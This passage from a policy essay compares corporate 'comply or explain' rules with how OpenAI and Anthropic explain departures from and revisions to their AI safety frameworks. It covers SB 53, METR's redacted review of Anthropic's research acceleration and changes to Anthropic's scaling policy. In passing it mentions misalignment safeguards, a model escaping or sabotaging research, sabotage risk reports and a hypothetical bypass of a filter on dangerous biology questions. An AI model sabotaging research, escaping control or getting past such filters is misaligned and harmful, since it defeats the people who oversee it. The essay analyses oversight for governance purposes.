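OpenAI also treated two kinds of uncertainty differently. It could not rule out High cybersecurity capability, so it assumed the model had it. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy, yet it proceeded as if the model lacked that ability. A company may have good grounds for this if its other evidence is strong, but here the evidence was mixed. *Model Evaluation*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model completed none of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios and consistently failed to keep its reasoning coherent across stages. But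 according to OpenAI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. The center's experts were involved in that work, so it doesn't show that the model could have made that progress alone.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company's substitute tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, supported its conclusion about autonomy. The spokesperson also said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

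On balance the text favours the critics, though less clearly than they claim. Gallagher points out that nobody had the job of settling the question before release. The question soon mattered again with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI describes in its safety report as its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards.

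### Scoring OpenAI's note

OpenAI denies that it departed from its framework, and the note counts here as a reinterpretation. It is still worth scoring as if it explained a departure, because otherwise a developer could avoid being scored by denying that it had departed. The scores below are based only on the safety report.

| Item | Mark | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | 1 | Identifies the disputed requirement, but does not quote it or accept that there was a shortfall |
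| Reason | 1 | Gives a relevant fact about the model, but no evidence of what OpenAI meant in April 2025 |
| Decision | 0 | Does not say who settled on this reading |
| Duration | 1 | Promises clearer wording in "future versions", with no date |
| Substitute | 2 | Describes the monitoring and says plainly what it cannot do |
| Clarity | 1 | Readable, but far from the opening claim about safeguards |
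| Outsiders | 1 | Describes a model escaping or sabotaging research, but not what that would mean for the public |
| Evidence | 1 | Cites its own substitute tests and monitoring |
| Timing | 1 | Published with the release |
| **Total** | **9** | |

Nine out of 18 seems about right for a note that is much more informative than boilerplate but omits some of what readers most need. OpenAI could have earned another point by publishing a draft or internal memo from 2025 showing that it had always meant to include the autonomy condition. It could have earned more by naming the people who decided on the interpretation and saying whether any of them disagreed.

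The mark for clarity is arguably too high. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating the associated safeguards" for High cybersecurity capability, and mentioned no exception there. Anyone who stopped reading at that point would have assumed that all the safeguards were in place. The FRC finds much the same fault in compliance statements that make readers hunt for the departures.

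The mark for timing is debatable too. The disputed safeguard concerned OpenAI's internal use of the model, and staff were already using the model when the note came out. If timing is measured from the start of internal use, the mark is 0. Reasonable raters could easily differ by two or three points overall, so a gap between 9 and 11 means very little, while a gap between 4 and 16 is much harder to attribute to the rater.

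### How a developer could game the sheet

A developer that knows the nine items can write a sentence for each, or have its own model draft them. Some of those sentences may be true but irrelevant. If an outside tester fell ill the same week the chief executive decided to beat a competitor to market, the developer could mention only the illness. It would get full marks for a checkable fact, and raters could not tell from the sheet that it had left out the chief executive's decision. Raters should at least check a few of the facts, for example by asking the outside team when it had access.

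The total can also mislead. A developer with full marks for departure, reason, decision, duration, clarity and timing would score 12, three more than OpenAI, even if it had put no substitute safeguard in place, offered no evidence and ignored the danger to outsiders. It would be safer to publish every mark and to treat a zero for outsiders or evidence as a failure, whatever the total.

Developers can manipulate even evidence. The invented developer's filter stopped 480 of 500 questions, but that result depends heavily on who wrote the questions. A developer could raise the figure by testing the filter on crude requests that no competent attacker would make, so the sheet reserves the second point for results that an outsider has checked.

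The sheet also favours unplanned departures, which are easier to explain than deliberate ones. The FRC's example of a good explanation comes from Rolls-Royce, which had to replace the head of its pay committee after a director left the board. A high score may therefore reflect the kind of departure more than the developer's honesty.

Applying the FRC's enthusiasm for departures to AI safety policies without some care would be a mistake. When an AI developer departs from a commitment it wrote for itself, the public will often get less protection than the developer promised, even if the explanation scores eighteen points.

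### When companies have to explain everything

If admitting a departure carries a stigma, one remedy is an "apply and explain" code, under which every company describes how it applies each principle, even if it does nothing unusual. Marco Becht has similarly proposed dropping "comply" and keeping only "explain". Mauritius switched to an "apply and explain" code in 2016, after years of brief and uninformative statements under comply-or-explain.

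Gowry, Soobaroyen and Agathee (2023), in *Exploring the quality of corporate governance disclosure*, examined 86 annual reports that listed Mauritian companies published under the new code. They checked each report for up to 97 items of information. If a company lacked something, such as a board charter, they accepted a reason for its absence instead. The reports contained about 59 per cent of the items on average, ranging from 19 to 80 per cent. Fewer than half of the companies both organised their explanations under the code's principles and made clear what they had not applied.

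Gowry and colleagues also found many examples of the old habits. One company claimed to have complied with the code "where applicable" but said elsewhere in its report that it had not adopted a board charter. Another explained a shortfall in gender balance by saying that its board considers gender diversity when it appoints directors. Several used the same phrase about sensitive information to avoid publishing each director's pay.

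The study doesn't show that the new approach made reporting worse, because it did not score reports from before the change in the same way. Mauritius is also unusual because two large shareholders control around half of its listed companies, and they can presumably find out what they want to know without reading the annual report. Still, requiring more explanations did not get rid of boilerplate. If AI developers had to describe how they applied every commitment in their frameworks, they would probably publish many more pages, and readers might find it harder to spot the paragraph about a departure.

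The researchers found some of the emptiest explanations by comparing one year's report with the next. The Mauritius Development Investment Trust wrote that it would introduce a whistleblowing policy "during the next financial year", and printed the same sentence a year later. The promise would have earned two points for duration on the scoring sheet the first time. Anyone scoring an AI developer's explanation should therefore compare it with the previous one, and give no points for a deadline the developer has already missed without saying why.

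## Getting someone with power to read and respond

A company faces no consequences for a bad explanation unless someone who reads it can put pressure on the board. The Cadbury committee gave that job to shareholders. If the arrangement works, shareholders should press companies that have poor reasons for a departure and leave alone those that have good ones, but there is little evidence that this happens.

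### Share prices and patience

In *'Comply or Explain': Market Discipline and Non-Compliance with the Combined Code* (2006), Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li studied FTSE 100 companies that repeatedly departed from the UK code. They found a link between a company's share price performance and investors' tolerance of its departures. Investors seemed to treat good financial results as enough justification and to pay little attention to the published reasons. If so, a company whose shares are rising can give almost any reason for a departure, and its shareholders will question that reason only after they have lost money.

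Companies that depart year after year are unusual, though, and the link could have other causes. For example, a company in trouble often replaces its chief executive, which can end a combined chair and chief executive role even if no investor objected to it.

Marks & Spencer shows how hard it is to separate the two. In March 2008 the retailer announced that its chief executive, Stuart Rose, would also become chairman. Legal & General, a large shareholder, publicly objected at once, so at least one investor didn't wait for the share price to fall. But the company issued a profit warning a week before its annual meeting that July, and about a fifth of shareholders then withheld their support from Rose. A year later about 38 per cent of votes backed a resolution calling for an independent chair. The board had written to shareholders to explain its decision, but we can't tell from the votes how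 many of them would have accepted the same letter from a company that was doing well.

In *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007), Sridhar Arcot and Valentina Bruno compared the performance of the British companies whose explanations Arcot and colleagues had sorted. Companies that departed for genuine reasons specific to their circumstances outperformed all the others, including those that followed every provision.

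This is probably the most encouraging finding for supporters of comply-or-explain, but it doesn't show that the departures or the explanations made companies more successful. Good managers may both run a business well and write clearly about it. A board with strong results may also feel secure enough to be frank. And if investors let successful companies depart while pressing weaker ones to comply, as MacNeil and Li suggest, the companies that still depart will tend to be successful. Investors' leniency wouldn't explain why companies with good reasons did better than companies with bad ones, though, so the explanations do seem to be somewhat informative.

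Evidence from Canada supports the same conclusion and has the same weakness. Canadian regulators publish governance guidelines, and since 2005 listed companies have had to disclose their practices and explain any departures from the guidelines. In *Governance Quality in a "Comply or Explain" Governance Disclosure Regime*, Yan Luo and Steven Salterio (2014) measured the governance quality of Canadian companies, taking into account explained alternatives as well as compliance. Companies with better governance on this measure tended to have higher value, but the causation may run the other way, because valuable companies can afford better boards and lawyers.

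Both performance studies could have found the same results even if no one had read the explanations. Investors might pay more for well-run companies because they can see good management in the accounts. A cleaner test would use a change that affected companies' explanations but not how the companies were run, such as a new disclosure rule that applied to only some of them.

### Why explanations go unread

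Suppose a fund owns 0.5 per cent of a £2 billion company, and a better chair would add 0.1 per cent to the company's value, or £2 million. The fund's clients would gain £10,000. If the fund manager charges 0.1 per cent a year, it would earn an extra £10 a year. Reading the explanation, meeting the board and rallying other shareholders would cost far more than that, and the other shareholders would get 99.5 per cent of the benefit for free.

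The Cadbury committee was counting on British institutions that owned most of the market and dealt with the same boards for years. Overseas investors held 57.7 per cent of UK quoted shares by value by the end of 2022, according to the Office for National Statistics. Many of them hold thousands of companies in dozens of countries.

Such investors often pay a proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how to vote at company meetings, to read the explanations for them. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. An adviser has to cover thousands of meetings, most of them within a few months, and checking a chair's start date against a nine-year limit is much quicker than deciding whether a refinancing justifies an exception. The advisers say they consider explanations, but companies complain that the advisers prefer compliance in practice. That complaint fits the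 former investment manager's account of why boards don't bother to depart.

Proxy advisers' recommendations affect how shareholders vote. Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen measured this effect for American votes on executive pay in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016). ISS examined a company's pay more closely if its shareholder returns fell below a cut-off. Companies just above and just below the cut-off were otherwise much alike, so Malenko and Shen could attribute the difference in votes to ISS. A negative recommendation reduced support by about 25 percentage points. In Britain, a drop that size could easily push the vote against a company past the 20 per cent at which it has to respond publicly. This is far better evidence of causation than the performance studies offer, although it concerns pay in the United States and not explanations in the UK.

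So the reader with the most influence over a British board may be an analyst with very little time to read its reasons. Glass Lewis has said it will stop giving recommendations under a single house policy in 2027. Clients with their own policies might weigh explanations more carefully, or they might automate different checklists.

Regulators generally don't hold individual companies to account for poor explanations. A company that publishes one has still met its legal duty, and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) mostly criticises companies as a group.

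Carillion, a British construction and outsourcing company, collapsed in January 2018 with nearly £7 billion of liabilities and £29 million in cash. In its last annual report, published ten months earlier, the company stated that it complied with the code, and KPMG gave a clean audit opinion. Investors therefore had no explanation to read. Some saw problems anyway. Standard Life Investments told a parliamentary inquiry that it had begun selling its shares in December 2015 because it was worried about the company's finances, strategy and governance.

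Standard Life protected its clients by selling its Carillion shares, but the sale did not protect Carillion's staff, pensioners and suppliers. Likewise, if an investor loses faith in an AI developer's safety decisions and sells its stake, the people a dangerous model might harm are no safer, because somebody else now owns the shares.

### Who could do this for AI

**Regulators** have the strongest powers. Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state's Attorney General can seek fines. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access to models. But a regulator sees mainly what the developer sends or what it knows to ask for, and it needs staff who can tell a sound technical reason from a bad one. It may also keep its work confidential.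 California has refused to confirm or deny an investigation of GPT-5.3-Codex, so outsiders can't tell whether any official has read OpenAI's note.

**Customers** can read the published documents and try the model. A government department or a bank can also put further questions in a contract, and it can switch suppliers. But it mainly cares whether the model works and keeps the customer's data safe. If a developer shortens its testing for biological-weapons risks, the customer gets the product sooner, while other people bear most of the risk.

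**Staff** see the most, including the messages about a competitor's launch date. They can object, resign or talk to the authorities. SB 53 protects employees who work on these safety risks if they report a breach of the act or a serious danger to public safety. Employers can still use money to discourage staff from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise not to criticise the company or give up their vested equity. OpenAI then abandoned the practice. Employees who hold shares also have a financial stake in the launch they might want to delay.

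Investors and outside evaluators have had an unusual amount to read since October 2026, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was examining its research.

### Safety thresholds in a share offering

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must file before it sells shares to the public. It amended the filing several times over the following weeks. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that an amendment in early November included new text on AI safety.

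That week Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" one of the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold, for automated AI research, is met by an observed or expected doubling in the pace of progress if AI is plausibly the cause. On 10 November, in a further amendment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

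A statement in a registration document has more legal force than one in a voluntary policy, because US law makes a company liable to investors for material misstatements in such a document, even unintentional ones. That gives Anthropic's lawyers a strong reason to check each sentence. But the law requires only that the statement be accurate and complete enough for someone buying shares, so Anthropic could satisfy it by accurately describing a reckless decision. The SEC doesn't vouch for the contents either, and every such filing must state this on its cover.

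Investors in Anthropic will also have less power than the shareholders the Cadbury committee had in mind. According to Anthropic, a company organised by its seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Ordinary investors can complain, but they could not outvote the founders on those matters even if they all voted together.

A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, so the founders' share does not elect most of the board. The trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. They come closest to the role the Cadbury committee gave shareholders, since they can remove the people who signed a bad explanation and shouldn't profit from the launch it was meant to justify. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz is doubtful. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026),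 he argued that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Mowshowitz also read the filing as a business plan built on AI that improves AI, in which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without such AI. If that reading is right, the news that Anthropic has met its threshold for accelerated research is a warning to the public and quite possibly good news for anyone buying the shares. Those investors will check whether the threshold statement is true, but there is much less reason to expect them to press for a slower release.

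### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models' risks are acceptable. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research, covering Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but that later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it.

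Anthropic seems to have responded. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, and said it expected the public report to change in the ways the updated review anticipated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

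The next investigation went much deeper. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. METR saw information including training metrics, computing power, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself.

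On 5 November METR published two documents. One, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that most of the team judged Anthropic's models to be improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

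The other document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared these findings with what Anthropic had told the public. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic and METR disagreed over a few words in the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR had also read the private version, and Brinsa compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private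 figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since its best guess was below two. But it left out the fact readers most needed, that Anthropic could not rule out having crossed the threshold. The threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, so with a central estimate that close to two, the company needed a reason to expect that the pace would not rise further. A reader with access found the difference by comparing the published text with the private one, whereas outsiders in OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had to argue from the published text.

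METR's findings may not be why Anthropic announced five days later that it had met the threshold. Anthropic had warned investors before METR published, its models had kept improving since July, and its lawyers had their own reasons for caution. The order of events is consistent with METR having had some influence, and Anthropic would have seen the findings before publication because it had the right to redact them. But METR had no power to make Anthropic do anything, and at most it made the August wording harder to repeat.

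### What METR could not publish

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's work. METR was free to publish its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

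Readers need that missing evidence to check whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The published estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so readers can't tell from them with any confidence whether the pace has doubled. The baselines also differ. METR compared the past year with an average since March 2024, while Anthropic's threshold, as Cotra summarises it, uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, which could well be higher. The other half of the test is whether AI is behind the speed-up, and Cotra points out that Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI was behind most of the continuing speed-up. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, had not seen the full report but still concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

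Anthropic's case for secrecy has some merit. If the evidence shows which research methods AI speeds up most, publishing it could help every rival go faster, and many safety advocates want to slow that race. But the same evidence is commercially valuable, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redacting served safety. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports.

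Most people saw even less than METR published. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as development being around twice as fast as a year earlier, which is fair as a headline but leaves out the range.

### Full reasons for one reader, a summary for the rest

METR was assessing risk, not a departure, but its arrangement with Anthropic suggests how a developer could explain a departure when publishing the reasons would be dangerous. The procedure below is an inference from the terms of that arrangement, and no developer appears to have used it to explain a departure.

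Suppose the developer that promised twenty working days of outside testing stops after ten. The team has found a way past the filter for dangerous biology questions, and the same method works on a model already on sale. The developer wants to release the corrected model immediately. It can't publish the method, and any developer could use "we found a security issue" as an excuse. So it writes a full explanation for a confidential reader and bases the public explanation on it.

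| Part of the explanation | Confidential reader gets | Public gets |
|---|---|---|
| The departure | Access logs and the exact safeguards tested | The promise and the ten days actually given, with no redactions |
| The reason | The trick, the test results and staff messages about the release date | That the filter has a flaw, which also affects the current model |
| The decision | Who argued for what | Who decided, and whether anyone senior objected |
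| The remaining risk | The full estimate and its uncertainty | The same conclusion with the same uncertainty |
| The redactions | Nothing removed | What kind of thing is missing, why, whether it matters and when it will appear |

The row on remaining risk is there because of the August report. A summary can leave out the evidence, but it shouldn't express more confidence than the full text. The confidential reader is the only outsider who can check this, so the developer should ask that reader for a signed sentence confirming that the summary is no more confident than the full text.

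The reader also needs the right to say whether the missing material matters. METR already does this in a sentence or two. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. The November assessment contained the opposite warning. From these statements, the public can learn how much of the argument it is taking on trust.

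A developer must not be able to block the reader's verdict. Anthropic had that power over an earlier review of a different section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. But if companies can veto reviews, the public will tend to see the ones that companies don't mind. The reviewers expected different terms in future, and Anthropic's redactions in November at least did not change METR's conclusions.

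Secrets differ in how long they deserve protection. The trick for beating the filter is dangerous until the developer has corrected or withdrawn every affected model, so the developer can promise in the public version to describe it by a date soon after that. A research method that would help competitors may stay valuable for longer, though perhaps not much longer in a field that moves this fast. Information that is only embarrassing deserves no protection, and a reader should look for it in staff messages about a competitor's launch. SB 53 already requires developers that redact their published safety documents to describe and justify the redactions as far as they can, and to keep the full text for five years.

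A rival's possible gain is also no reason to withhold evidence from a regulator that can keep it confidential. The developer should therefore send the full explanation both to experts such as METR, who can't delay a release or impose a fine, and to an official who can, but who may lack the expertise to assess it. Anthropic could also send a copy to the trustees who choose most of its board. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report, which would get it to people with power, but long after the decisions it describes.

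Timing is the hardest part. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, while the developer with a leaking filter has perhaps a day or two. The developer can get a confidential reading that quickly only if the reader already knows the company, has access to its systems and has agreed to the redaction rules.

Anthropic has begun to build something like this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and desks in its offices, though Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). People who share an office with a company's staff for months may start to see things its way, and an evaluator that depends on access has a reason not to displease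 the company. Rotating the team would help with the first problem, and the developer could address the second by publicly committing to keep access open for a fixed term, whatever the evaluator writes.

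## Changing the policy instead of departing from it

An AI developer that doesn't want to explain a departure from its framework can often rewrite the rule first, and it can do so on the day it needs the change. A UK listed company can't rewrite the code it reports against, because the FRC sets it, and the FRC gives companies plenty of warning of changes. It published the 2024 code in January 2024, and the code first applied to financial years beginning in January 2025.

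### What SB 53 requires

California's law on AI safety frameworks is much more lenient about revising a framework than about departing from it. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each company must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and how the company will update the framework.

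The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its framework or failing to publish a required document, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

The act doesn't define "material", and it sets no test the justification has to pass. A developer could write that it cut outside testing to keep up with competitors, and that would apparently be enough. A bill analysis from the California Legislature states that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The main limit on the content is the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements. A developer therefore probably can't invent a technical reason for a commercial decision, but it can give a bad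 reason if that is its real reason.

| What the company does | UK listed company | Large developer under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Departs from the rule and explains | Lawful | Violation |
| Departs and says nothing | Breaks a listing rule | Violation |
| Revises the rule and explains | Not possible | Lawful |
| Revises the rule and says nothing | Not possible | Violation, if the change is material |

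A developer that wants to give its outside team ten working days instead of twenty can depart from its policy once or revise it. If it departs and explains why, it has published evidence of its own violation, and the twenty-day rule still applies to its next release. Changing "twenty" to "ten" and writing a paragraph about the change breaks no law, and the weaker rule then covers every later release. Its lawyers would probably recommend the revision, mainly because few companies want to sign an admission that they broke the law. The $1 million penalty matters less, since it is under 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of even the smallest company covered.

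California's law is defensible as written. If an explanation excused every breach, developers would have little reason to keep their promises. But if they couldn't revise their frameworks, bad rules would stay in force while the models changed every few months. A duty to justify revisions at least makes them public.

But the 30-day deadline means customers can be using a model for weeks before the developer justifies changing its rule. A developer that revises its rule on 1 June and releases the model on 2 June has until 1 July to publish its justification. The new text has the same deadline, so it is unclear whether a revision counts before it is published. The Attorney General could argue that the old rule binds the developer until the new one is on its website, but no court appears to have decided this. The act also doesn't require a developer to keep the old version online or to mark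 what it changed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, except that developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and must write more detailed frameworks. Depending on how much detail New York requires, this could make it harder for a developer to revise its framework by replacing a firm commitment with a vague one.

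SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no lawsuit or fine under it appears to have become public. The state's first annual reports, due by January 2027, will contain anonymised information about safety incidents and about reports from staff, but they need not show whether any developer broke its framework or how often developers rewrote theirs.

Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework it wrote for regulators, so it can probably rewrite the policy without having to justify doing so to California. It has still published reasons for its changes.

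### Clauses that loosen a rule in advance

A developer can also write the exception into the framework from the start. When it later uses the exception, it has neither departed from the framework nor revised it, so SB 53 may not require it to justify the decision. The public would then depend on whatever explanation the developer promised in the clause.

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, had an emergency clause. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. It would do so only in consultation with governments.

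The version 2 policies that followed had a footnote about a more ordinary situation, in which another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and so puts the world at serious risk. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, on the grounds that it would add little to the existing danger. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause with more conditions. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would also have to judge that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to keep them stronger than the rival's.

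| Clause | What allows the loosening | What the developer promises to tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency | The case for loosening, as far as possible |
| Anthropic, version 2 footnote | A rival without equivalent safeguards | The overall level of risk from AI, including its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A confirmed rival system without comparable safeguards | That it is making the change, with information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's |

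OpenAI's promised explanation would be the easiest to check, because an outsider could compare the two companies' safeguards. Only Anthropic's emergency clause commits the company to giving its full argument. The footnote requires the least explanation, since Anthropic could acknowledge a high level of risk and lobby the US government for regulation, as it had also promised, without saying which safeguard it had lowered. None of the three commits the developer to a date for restoring its safeguards, although the FRC would ask a company for one if its departure were temporary.

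In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic reversed this exception. It now promises to delay development for safety only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether such conditions hold. Under the footnote, its safeguards stayed in place if it didn't know what its rivals were doing, whereas the new terms leave it free to continue in that case.

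The new version commits Anthropic to doing less, but it promises a fuller explanation. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. If it does so when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, say how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

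### Anthropic's revisions in 2024 and 2025

An October 2024 entry on the web page where Anthropic (2026) records changes to its policy lists four ways the company fell short in the first year. The policy required new tests every three months, and the latest round finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step. Tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic had also replaced some of the tasks named in the policy without updating the text.

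This declaration is unusually candid and gives reasons for most of the departures. But the same entry announced a new version of the policy that removed some of the requirements Anthropic had missed. The new version extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It also replaced the fixed safety margin with a rough estimate because nobody could yet predict capabilities well enough to set a fixed one. These reasons are plausible, and testing three days late probably made no difference to anyone's safety, but a three-day delay didn't require a three-month extension.

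In March 2025, Anthropic made a change that was harder to notice. It had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it built a model that needed the third, ASL-3. In version 2.1 of its policy, it dropped this promise and committed instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. Anthropic explains in its changelog that defining the levels in sequence would add unnecessary complexity, because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. About seven weeks later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, without having published a definition of ASL-4.

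Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the main version history did not explicitly flag the change, though a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the descriptions of major changes on the company's website. Someone who read only the summary would have missed that the promise had been dropped. The SB 53 duty has the same weakness, because a developer can publish a whole new framework with a justification and leave readers to find the differences.

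Anthropic revised the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before first putting it into effect. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the security had to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee acting alone, and all insiders working for a state.

ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from getting help with weapons. Anthropic's published reason for the change was that people were more likely to get this help by tricking the model than through an employee who stole it. That is a decent argument about the threat, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic changed the policy the week before the standard would have applied. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company would have met the requirement as originally written.

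### Version 3.0 and the commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what others do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

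Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

However, the old footnote already let Anthropic lower its requirements if it could point to a rival that had moved ahead without safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic no longer needs to show that such a rival exists.

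The timing suggests another possible motive, though the evidence is mixed. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. That gave Anthropic a reason to want different rules. Crossing the threshold would have obliged it to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. But Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, which was more than its reading of the old rule required, while it was preparing to replace that rule.

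Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that their initial reaction was "rather negative". They noted that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause but was not lowering any existing safeguards. They saw the new risk reports and roadmap of safety goals as meant to compensate.

The risk reports do contain something close to comply-or-explain. In each one, Anthropic must discuss noteworthy cases where its safeguards deviated, even temporarily, from those described in the previous report, and how this affected the level of risk. It must also list the roadmap goals it failed to meet. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind after reading the August one, because Anthropic had disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to. His approval depends on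 the company not silently leaving out the worst of it.

Anthropic could still pause after dropping the commitment. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had made clear in version 3.1 that it was free to do this whenever it saw fit. But unless one of the conditions about competitors applies, it is equally free to resume without departing from its policy.

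### The thresholds that changed in 2026

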